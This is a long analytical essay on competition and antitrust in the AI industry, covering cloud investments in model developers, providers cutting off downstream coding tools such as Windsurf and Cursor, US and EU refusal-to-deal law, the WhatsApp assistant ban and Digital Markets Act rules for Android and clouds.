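Defenders of these deals have a strong case for the early years. A new developer needed billions of dollars and thousands of chips before it had many customers, and few ordinary investors could supply both. Cloud companies could, and developers' promises of future spending made it safer for them to build the data centres. Without such partnerships, fewer frontier developers might have emerged. Takeovers and hiring deals can also encourage people to start companies, since investors will take more risks if they expect a large firm to buy them out.

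The argument that developers need cloud companies' money has become weaker. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 in a round led by the investment firms GIC and Coatue, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and Mowshowitz calculates from its filing that it still has $131 billion on hand. It no longer needs a cloud company's investment to survive. It still needs machines, and a long contract is a reasonable way to get them, but such a contract does not require the supplier to own shares in the customer or see its technology.

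Whether an investor would gain from excluding its partner's rivals depends partly on the size of its stake. Suppose a cloud company makes $100 million a year renting computers to an independent developer. If it cuts that developer off, some customers move to its partner, which earns an extra $200 million. The partner also rents more computers, which brings the cloud company $40 million, so the cloud company loses $60 million on computing overall. Its share of the partner's extra earnings would be $24 million with a 12% stake, which would not cover the loss, and $200 million with full ownership. Exclusion is profitable only if the stake is above 30%, because 30% of $200 million is $60 million.

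This reassuring result for small stakes doesn't hold when computers are scarce. If another customer is waiting to rent the same machines at the same price, cutting off the developer costs the cloud company nothing, and even a 12% stake makes it worthwhile. But the plan fails if the developer can rent from another company, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. The danger is therefore greatest in a general shortage, when a small developer has no other supplier.

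Better evidence would separate the effects of a shortage from those of favouritism. An authority could compare how long similar start-ups waited for chips, and what they paid, during the same months at clouds with and without a large stake in a developer. Longer waits everywhere would point to a shortage. Foreclosure would be the better explanation if waits grew mainly at the investors' clouds and those clouds supplied the machines to the developers they had backed for less than the start-ups had offered. The FTC had the power to demand such records but sent its orders only to the firms in the partnerships.

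Much of the evidence on Hugging Face is public. Anyone can record how soon after release a new model runs properly on AMD's or Google's chips, and how fast it runs on them compared with Nvidia's. Measurements made before the takeover closes would provide a baseline for checking whether Nvidia later keeps its promise.

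## Can a model provider shut out the companies that build on it?

Like SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a reason to favour their own products. They sell their models to the makers of programming tools and compete with them through Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist, respectively. Brookings points out that when Claude Code came out in February 2025, it competed directly with Cursor, one of Anthropic's best customers. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's product chief, called competing with customers a "delicate question for all of the labs", according to Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from a policy group at Vanderbilt University.

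Investments can create the same conflict of interest. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and runs partly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to serve Harvey better than other legal start-ups, though Ramzanali and Rajan offer no evidence that it does.

Suppose an independent tool charges a programmer $100 a month and pays a provider $60 of that for its model. Answering the programmer's requests costs the provider $25, so it earns $35. If the programmer used the provider's own tool at the same price, the provider would spend $25 on the model and $15 on running the tool, and earn $60. If the provider cut off the independent tool, it would therefore gain $25 a month for each user who switched to its own tool and lose $35 for each user who didn't. The cutoff would raise its profit only if more than 58% of users switched.

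### Ways to disadvantage a customer

Besides refusing access, a provider can answer an application developer's requests more slowly or pass some of them to a weaker model, which can be hard to notice. In June 2026, Anthropic silently redirected some requests about advanced AI development from its new model, Fable 5, to a less capable one, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document, but users could not tell which answers it affected. After researchers complained, the company apologised and made each switch visible. The restriction applied to people building AI models, but a provider could treat a competing application the same way.

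Pricing can also put outside tools at a disadvantage. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked tools such as OpenCode, which had been posing as Claude Code to run on customers' flat-rate subscriptions. VentureBeat quotes a programmer's estimate that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices, while the top subscription cost $200. An independent tool that pays API prices cannot match that price for heavy users. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, in which a company charges its rivals so much for an input, compared with its own retail price, that an equally efficient rival can't make a profit.

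Anthropic said that the outside tools caused faults it could not diagnose. It also had an ordinary commercial reason, since a flat price relies on most subscribers using much less than the maximum, and the outside tools let agents work all night. OpenCode's creator responded by arranging with OpenAI to let customers use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode.

A provider can also supply its older models but withhold the newest, as OpenAI did to Cursor in 2026. Because programmers quickly move to the best model, this could do almost as much harm as a complete refusal.

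The remaining method is to learn from customers and then compete with them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned about this twice in 2026. His essay "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", quoted in TechRadar's *'The last thing any of us want'*, described a world in which every company is "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". In July he added that businesses pay for tokens and also hand over the knowledge that makes the models useful. He meant instructions, the tools that agents use and, above all, the corrections people make when a model is wrong. He also complained that AI companies train freely on the open internet but forbid customers to train on their models.

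As a remedy, Nadella proposed that companies keep their data in "proprietary learning environments" in the cloud and use software that lets them switch between models. Microsoft sells both (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it also profits when customers use those companies' models.

His warning is plausible, but there is no documented case of it happening. OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers not to train on their data by default, which should keep a law firm's corrections out of the next model if they keep the promise. But a provider can see from its own invoices, without reading anybody's documents, that legal start-ups are doubling their spending every few months, and that may be enough for it to decide which application to build next.

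### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Google's terms forbid using its services "to develop models that compete with the Services", and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Brookings quoted all three in March 2026 and concluded that each provider has an explicit policy of disconnecting competing application developers.

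Going by the quoted wording, this is true only of Anthropic. A programming tool is a competing product but not a competing model, so the Google and OpenAI clauses would not cover it. If Anthropic enforced its clause literally, it would have to drop or specially approve most of the programming tools that use Claude. It hasn't tried to, but a developer cannot tell from the text whether it will. A provider can also drop a customer without such a clause, by ending the contract or declining to renew it.

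### Windsurf, OpenAI, xAI and Cursor

In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, a popular programming tool with annual revenue of about $100 million. Within a month, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would withdraw nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for its Claude 3 models. Windsurf got less than a week's notice, according to its own *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now published under the name of its later owner, Cognition. Windsurf had been willing to pay, and other suppliers of Claude could not meet its needs in time. It removed the models for free users unless they had their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some users left for competitors.

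Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and because Anthropic was short of computing power, which it wanted to use for lasting partnerships (*Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, The Decoder, 2025). Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that Anthropic also did so because Windsurf competed with Claude Code.

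Later events support Kaplan's first reason. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition, an independent start-up, agreed on 14 July to buy the rest of the company. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had access to Claude again, in a newer version. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, but it no longer seemed likely to belong to OpenAI. Anthropic also supplied Cursor, a more important competitor, throughout this period.

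In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and that Anthropic called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that testing rival models was standard in the industry and helped to improve safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, according to the Wired story carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Both companies therefore accepted that rivals may test each other's models, but they disagreed about what OpenAI had been doing.

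In January 2026, xAI staff found that they could no longer use Claude in Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was itself a customer of Anthropic, so Anthropic was controlling who could use another company's product. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told his team that productivity would suffer but that the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. Six months later, xAI's parent and Cursor released Grok 4.5 together, and SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion. Anthropic's refusal may have helped slightly to create a stronger competitor.

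OpenAI reacted to that takeover much as Anthropic had reacted to Windsurf's. On 28 August 2026 it announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra, at all. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says it did so because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to leave within a limited time after a change of owner. Cursor said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic.

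A few hours later, an Anthropic co-founder said the company would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anthropic had thought it odd to sell Claude to Windsurf when OpenAI was about to own it, but was now selling more of Claude to Cursor, which SpaceX already owned. However, SpaceX rents a great many computers to Anthropic, whereas Windsurf had nothing comparable to bargain with.

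OpenAI let the November deadline pass, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, by then called Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, with stricter limits on how SpaceX may use the models' output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The outcome is consistent with both OpenAI's stated worry about broken terms and the view that OpenAI used the cut-off as a bargaining threat.

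All four disputes involved a rival model developer, either as the user or as the user's actual or expected owner. None shows a provider cutting off an independent application developer merely because its application was too successful. Providers can reasonably fear that a rival will train on their models' answers, but being owned by a rival is not evidence of copying, and Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of it.

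### Does exclusion work if customers can switch?

Refusing a developer access to a model does little damage if the developer can buy an equally good one elsewhere. Brookings considered the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about equally capable at coding in early 2026, and therefore doubted that exclusion would work. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that providers may take turns in the lead, each holding something like a monopoly for a few months. An application developer cut off during those months could lose its customers before the other models caught up.

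Suppose the earlier example has three equal providers, A, B and C. Each supplies its model to independent tools that together have 100 users, and earns $35 per user. If a provider refuses to supply these tools, a fifth of their users move to the provider's own tool, where it earns $60 per user. The rest stay with their current tools, which switch to another model. If all three providers refuse, the independent tools close and the 300 users divide equally among the providers' own tools.

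| What the providers do | A's monthly profit from these users |
|---|---|
| All three supply the independent tools | $3,500 |
| Only A refuses | $1,200 |
| B and C refuse, A supplies | $9,100 |
| All three refuse | $6,000 |

A, B and C each do better by supplying the tools, whatever the other two do, but all three would be better off if they all refused. An agreement to refuse would be an illegal boycott under section 1 of the Sherman Act or Article 101, but it is generally legal for each company to adopt the same rule independently. Because there are only three companies, and each can see at once when another resumes supply, they might all keep refusing without any agreement. Open-weight models would then be the independent tools' main alternative.

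The table also assumes that A has room for B's and C's former customers. If A has machines for only 100 users, it earns $3,500 by supplying independent tools and $6,000 by filling the machines with users of its own tool. A then earns more by refusing, even if B and C go on supplying, as long as its own tool can attract 100 users. Lack of capacity can therefore be an honest explanation for a refusal and also the condition in which refusing is most profitable.

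### The law on refusing to deal

An American court would probably have dismissed a claim by Windsurf. The case resembles Aspen Skiing, the ski-pass case, in some ways, because Anthropic had supplied Windsurf voluntarily, then turned it down even though it was willing to pay, and went on selling the same product to others. But Windsurf would also have had to prove that Anthropic gave up profit solely to harm competition. If computing capacity was scarce, Anthropic could have sold Windsurf's share to another customer without losing any profit.

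The Supreme Court narrowed the Aspen exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A federal law required Verizon, a telephone company, to share its local network with rivals. A customer of one rival sued, claiming that Verizon filled rivals' orders slowly to drive their customers away. The Court ruled that the alleged delays did not violate the Sherman Act. It reasoned that a duty to share can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms, and that making competitors negotiate may help them collude. *Trinko* makes it hard to sue over slow service as well as outright refusal. In 2009 the Court added that a company with no duty to supply its rivals is not liable for a margin squeeze unless its retail price is unlawfully low.

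Anthropic was also too small to be a monopoly. In an influential 1945 opinion, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 32% in mid-2025. Its 55% share in September 2026 would still be too small, unless a court accepted a narrower market, such as models for programming.

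European law started from a similar position. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a larger publisher to deliver it through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner, had no objective justification, and concerned a service with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner could sell his paper by post and in shops, so he was unlikely to meet this test.

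The Court has since limited the cases in which the *Bronner* test applies. It held in 2011 that a margin squeeze can be an abuse even if rivals could manage without the input, and in 2021 that the test does not protect a dominant company that gives access on unfair terms. The most important change came in February 2025, after Google had refused to make an Italian company's app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. The Court decided that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse if access would make an app more attractive to consumers, even if the app could survive without it. Google could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop what the app needed within a reasonable time, and could charge a suitable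 fee.

A model API seems to fit this description well, because providers build it for outside developers. A dominant provider that cut off a competing application would therefore find it much harder to defend itself in the EU than in the United States. EU courts normally presume dominance at a share of 50%, but Menlo's estimates cover only American customers, so they don't show whether any provider reaches that share in the EU. A shortage of computers might justify cutting off access, though the Android Auto judgment did not settle that.

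Other European rules help less. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider but does not protect customers whom a provider drops. The Digital Markets Act bans several kinds of discrimination by gatekeepers, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

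### The neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to impose a duty on model providers like the ones it once placed on railways and telephone companies. Their model bill would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in prices, access, speed, reliability or the model versions offered. A provider's own applications would count as customers, as would its partners, its investors and the companies it has invested in. A provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as everyone could buy it on the same terms.

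The bill would also bar providers from giving affiliated companies priority when computers are scarce, charging customers for switching or for using several models, or using a developer's confidential business information to compete with it. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing and prioritising customers. The ban on favouring affiliates responds to an FTC finding, which Ramzanali and Rajan cite, that a cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for chips to serve a developer it had partnered with.

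They prefer a statute because antitrust suits are slow and bind one company at a time, and voluntary promises are weak. The FTC could try to write a rule under its existing powers, but providers would certainly challenge it in court. A recent ruling on net neutrality supports their caution. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the latest American rule requiring internet providers to treat all traffic alike, because Congress had not given the Federal Communications Commission the power to impose it.

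The bill applies to anyone of any size who offers a foundation model across state lines, so a newcomer with 1% of the market would have the same duties as Anthropic. It also bans selling a model together with any product that the model doesn't need. Read literally, that would stop Google from including Gemini in its office package, which many customers presumably like.

### Investment, safety and "similarly situated" customers

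The objection from *Trinko* is that companies will spend less on models if they must share them with competitors. It has limited force here because the bill would not cap prices, so a provider could charge every developer enough to recover its costs. The objection is stronger when a competitor wants access in order to copy the model. The bill's list of exceptions doesn't mention training a rival model, so a provider would have to persuade a court that refusing such a customer was reasonable. Guaranteed access could also weaken competitors' incentive to build alternatives, as xAI's reaction to losing Claude suggests.

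Refusals made for safety reasons are harder to regulate. The bill has exceptions for foreign adversaries, sanctioned organisations, fraud and security incidents, but the clause on fraud and security is so badly drafted that, read literally, it excuses providers from protecting against fraud instead of letting them refuse service to prevent it. Even a well-drafted exception might not cover a provider that releases a model with dangerous hacking skills to a few vetted customers before anyone else. Providers also mix safety with commercial reasons. Anthropic defended its restrictions on Fable 5 by citing both its ban on building competing AI and the risk that foreign adversaries would use the model to improve their chips. OpenAI cited its responsibility for how people use Astra when it withheld the model from a competitor's tool. A regulator would need internal documents to judge which reason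 mattered more, and sometimes both would be genuine.

Then someone has to decide which customers are similarly situated. Ramzanali and Rajan state that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. But Anthropic could have replied that a company about to join OpenAI is not in the same situation as an independent one, and the bill leaves open whether ownership by a rival is a relevant difference. Equal prices might also be unfair, because a tool that sends short requests at night is cheaper to serve than one that sends long requests at midday. Comparing a provider's own application with an outside one is harder still. Anthropic doesn't charge Claude Code for API use, so a regulator would have to work out what the price should have been.

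A minimum notice period would avoid most of these questions. OpenAI gave Cursor about two and a half months' notice that it would lose access to OpenAI's models, the most their contract allowed, while Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week. With as much notice as Cursor, Windsurf would still have had Claude when Cognition agreed to buy it. A rule could guarantee every paying developer a few months' notice, except in cases of proven misuse. A determined provider could still exclude a competitor, but the competitor would have time to move to another model, which is its best protection as long as other providers are willing to sell.

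## Do owners of phones, messaging apps and clouds decide which assistants people use?

The companies that own phone software, messaging apps and office programs influence which assistants people use, but have not controlled the choice so far. An assistant with an excellent model can still struggle to find users because people already have these companies' products open. Yet ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the European Union, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. That is more than a third of the population, although none of the big phone makers has made ChatGPT its main assistant. Answering typed questions requires little access to the rest of the phone, but an assistant that reads messages and orders taxis needs access to other apps, and Google or Apple decides whether to grant it.

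### Defaults, bundles and reserved features

A default is the product that opens unless the user picks another, and the best evidence on its effect comes from search engines. In a 2025 field experiment, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, and the market share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep using it. They also changed some people's default to Bing, and many never changed it back. People apparently stay with a default partly because they don't pay attention to it and partly because they have never tried the alternative. A menu of choices on a new phone may therefore do little for an assistant that few people know.

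Bundling limits what a rival can charge. Suppose a company values an independent assistant at $20 a month per employee and the one included in its office software at $14. It has already paid for the office software, so it would pay at most $6 more for the independent assistant. If answering an employee's requests costs the independent developer $8 a month, the developer would lose money at that price, even though the company prefers its assistant.

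The bundled assistant isn't free either, since the software company can raise the price of the package to cover its cost. When Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions in Australia, it raised the annual price of the personal plan from A$109 to A$159. Australia's competition authority sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million subscribers.

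The owner of a device or app can also reserve some functions for its own assistant, or block other assistants entirely, which Meta tried on WhatsApp.

### Meta closes WhatsApp to rival assistants

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. Meta designed it for customer service, such as an airline answering passengers' questions. Developers of AI assistants used it too, so people could message ChatGPT like any other contact. OpenAI counted 50 million people using ChatGPT this way, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*.

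On 15 October 2025 Meta announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants in WhatsApp, and it enforced the ban from 15 January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw their chatbots, which left people with Meta AI, Meta's built-in assistant.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp. It widened the case to cover the ban and imposed interim measures, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* recounts. Brazil's authority also secured an exemption for Brazilian users. The European Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025. In February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally sets out what a company must answer, and said it might order Meta to readmit rivals during the investigation.

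Meta readmitted rival assistants on 4 March, for a fee. Ribera (2026), the Commission's head of competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was so high that rivals could not sustain it, but gave no figure. Even a small charge per message adds up. If the fee were five cents a reply, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the developer about $15 a month, most of the revenue from a $20 monthly subscription.

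The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the earlier ban. It sent further objections in April, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives the maximum fine for non-compliance as 10% of annual turnover, with further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, but no later than June 2029.

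Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had argued earlier that the API was not a key distribution channel for chatbots. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected this argument in its full decision, along with Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

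Meta's argument about distribution is reasonable for OpenAI, because most ChatGPT users reach it through its own app or website. The argument is weaker for small assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which Ribera also named. They have no famous brand to draw people to their own apps, and a chat inside WhatsApp spares a new user from installing anything.

### The test for an interim order

The Commission may impose interim measures if a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and waiting for a final decision risks serious and irreparable harm to competition. The measures must be proportionate. The Commission had used this power only once before under the current regulation, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. National authorities face a lower threshold, which Kirkwood says helps explain why some moved faster on WhatsApp.

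On the first condition, the Commission found that WhatsApp had probably dominated the European market for consumer messaging since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had probably abused this position by closing an interface that it had built for others and previously let them use. On urgency, it argued that early users and their data could give one assistant a lead that later rivals could not overcome.

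The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission can establish an abuse more easily when a company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. It still expects the main case to depend on whether rival assistants can do without WhatsApp. That test may be too strict, because the Android Auto judgment dropped it for platforms that a company has built for others. Meta's best answer may be that it built the API for airlines and shops, and that an assistant competing with its own is a different kind of customer.

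Treating a company more strictly for withdrawing access than for refusing it also gives companies a reason not to open new interfaces, if they cannot later close them or start charging for them.

The EU's General Court could still suspend the order, but Meta would have to request this, because an appeal does not suspend an order automatically. One company has won a suspension before. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license its system for dividing Germany into sales areas. The court suspended that order within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew it. But the order required IMS to share something it had always kept to itself, whereas Meta only has to return to its own earlier terms.

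### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Digital Markets Act is meant to reduce the need for such long cases. Under Article 102, the Commission has to define a market, show that a company dominates it and prove an abuse, whereas under the Act it only has to designate the company as a gatekeeper for a particular service.

The Act covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, messaging apps, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains the two routes to designation. On the first, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these thresholds:

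| What the company must have | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Size | €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one |
| Reach | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| A lasting position | The same reach in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The Commission can also investigate a company that misses the thresholds and designate it based on factors such as its market position, network effects and customers' difficulty in switching.

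The Commission used the second route for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. They sell mainly to businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. The Commission opened its investigations in November 2025, told both companies in June 2026 that it expected to designate their clouds, and did so on 8 December, making them the first clouds designated under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites nearly two decades of leadership and proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to leave, and adds that the companies' investments in AI strengthen both advantages.

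Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. They must let customers move data out continuously and in real time, and must not hinder switching between software services on the cloud. If the Commission counts a language model as such a service, Amazon would not be allowed to make it hard for a hospital to replace one model on Bedrock with another. But Kirkwood points out that legislators wrote few of the duties with clouds in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits cloud services. The duties still do not apply to Google's cloud, the third largest.

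The European Commission, which enforces the Act, published its first review of it in April 2026. The Commission found the Act "fit for purpose" and did not add generative AI to the list of services it covers. The Act can still apply to an assistant that is part of a designated service, as Gemini is on Android, or that fits an existing category.

ChatGPT might count as a search engine or a virtual assistant under the Digital Markets Act. *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU's sights* (Bonini, 2026) reported on 30 July that ChatGPT had passed the user threshold and that the Commission was considering designating it a gatekeeper. The report probably confused that law with the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and risks to the public and also has a threshold of 45 million users. A month later the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (European Commission,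 *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must now assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers data, but it has no new duties towards competitors.

OpenAI is worth far more than €75 billion, but it opened ChatGPT's search function to everybody only in February 2025. ChatGPT therefore cannot yet have had 45 million users as a search engine in each of three financial years, so the Commission would have to use the second route or wait.

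### Opening Android to other assistants

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. On those phones, users can activate Gemini by saying "Hey Google", and it can use what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. Assistants that people install themselves can do very little of this. The Digital Markets Act already required Google, in general terms, to give competitors the same access to Android's functions as its own services have. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what that meant for AI, and it adopted a binding decision on 16 July.

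The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must share free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. A competing assistant will be able to respond to its own wake word, for example, or open a supermarket's app in the background and order everything on a shopping list. Google must make most of the features work by 1 August 2027, but has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

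The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes a second decision made that day, about the search data that helped make it hard for rivals to catch up with Google. From January 2027, Google must sell this data in anonymised form to competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web, at a price set by a formula.

Google may limit five of the Android features, including those that let an assistant act inside other apps, to assistants that pass a privacy and security certification. Caution is reasonable, since hidden instructions in a message might trick a badly protected assistant into forwarding somebody's emails. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that these are the features a competitor needs most. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies and appoints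 the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from access. The article suggests a possible explanation, that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the headphones and watches in Apple's case. It also criticises the looser technical wording and fewer public progress reports, which will make it harder for outsiders to notice if Google fails to comply.

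The decision leaves defaults alone. Phone makers may still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and take money for doing so.

### Payments for defaults in the United States

In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the exclusive default. Google spent $26.3 billion on such deals in 2021, and they covered about half of all American searches. The Justice Department asked Mehta to ban the payments and make Google sell its Chrome browser. It also wanted the remedies to cover AI, because in January 2025 Google had begun paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones.

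In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale or ban the payments, but he included Gemini in the remedies. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It cannot require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get the Play app store, or make payments for one product depend on the placement of another. It may still pay to have Gemini installed or made the default. Mehta reasoned that a complete ban on payments would badly hurt companies that rely on the money, such as the browser maker Mozilla, and that Google already faced new competition from generative AI. He later limited default contracts, including those for AI products, to one year.

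OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore bid for a place on Samsung's phones every year, but the company that earns the most from each user can afford the highest bid. If a default brings Google $10 a year per phone and a newcomer $6, Google can win every annual auction without an exclusive contract. The one-year limit does more for a rival whose product has improved than for one that simply has less money.

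Google appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington in January 2026, and the Justice Department did the same in February. Google asked to postpone sharing its search data with competitors during the appeal, but it did not ask to postpone the limits on contracts.

### Rules in advance or one case at a time

The dates of these cases make the usual contrast between fast rules and slow lawsuits look too simple.

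| Case | Proceedings began | Decision | Rivals or customers due to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping, EU competition law | 2010 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Google search, US competition law | October 2020 | September 2025 | From late 2025 |
| WhatsApp, EU interim measures | December 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, Digital Markets Act | November 2025 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
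| AI on Android, Digital Markets Act | January 2026 | July 2026 | Mostly by August 2027 |

Ordinary competition cases are slow. Kirkwood cites a study for the Commission in which such investigations took almost four years on average, before any appeal. Court proceedings in Google Shopping, a case about Google favouring its own price-comparison service, ended only in 2024. In 2015 the EU began investigating Google's contracts requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser, and the Court of Justice confirmed a €4.125 billion fine on 2 July 2026, PPC Land reports.

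Yet an interim order under competition law brought the quickest relief in the table. The Digital Markets Act has applied to Android since March 2024, so makers of competing assistants will have waited nearly three and a half years for most of the access it requires. The Commission has also been slow to enforce the Act's other duties. In March 2024 it began investigating whether Google favoured its own services in search results and restricted app developers from sending customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, but it fined Google €460 million and €430 million over these practices only in the second half of 2026.

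The Act also did not cover WhatsApp's ban, even though Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp, because, according to Steptoe, none of the Act's duties applied. WhatsApp has to work with competing messaging services, but nothing in the Act's list of duties requires it to admit AI assistants to an interface for businesses. Legislators agreed on the list in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and a list of that kind will probably miss new restrictions that owners devise. Article 102 is vague enough to cover new conduct, but that vagueness also makes it hard for companies to know in advance what it forbids.

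Critics of the Act also argue that it delays products. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones for about five months after their American release and blamed the Act's requirements. The delay hurt users, though Apple also had an interest in making the law look burdensome. Sharing a phone's functions with competitors takes engineering work, and a company may build fewer of them if it has to share each one on the day it launches.

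How readily an authority should use interim orders depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose *p* is the probability that the owner has broken the law, *H* the harm from wrongly excluding rivals during the investigation, and *C* the harm from ordering access that the law doesn't require. An order is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If exclusion would do nine times as much harm as a mistaken order, an order is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 10%.

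The legal test is stricter because the Commission must also show an apparent violation. For WhatsApp, *C* looks small, since Meta only had to restore terms it had chosen itself. It would be much larger for Android, where Google has to build and secure new connections that would be hard to remove. The slower procedure, with a public consultation on a draft, therefore makes more sense for Android, although it gave Google time to obtain later deadlines and the certification scheme.

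Android should also provide better evidence on how much the owner of a phone's software influences people's choices. From August 2027, competing assistants in Europe should have most of Gemini's functions, while Google need not give them the same access in the United States. If Gemini's share then falls on European Android phones but not on American ones, features reserved for Gemini were holding its rivals back. If its share stays the same in both places, people probably either prefer Gemini or keep whatever came with the phone. Comparing phones whose manufacturers chose a different default would help separate those two explanations.

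## How far do open-weight models limit the power of closed ones?

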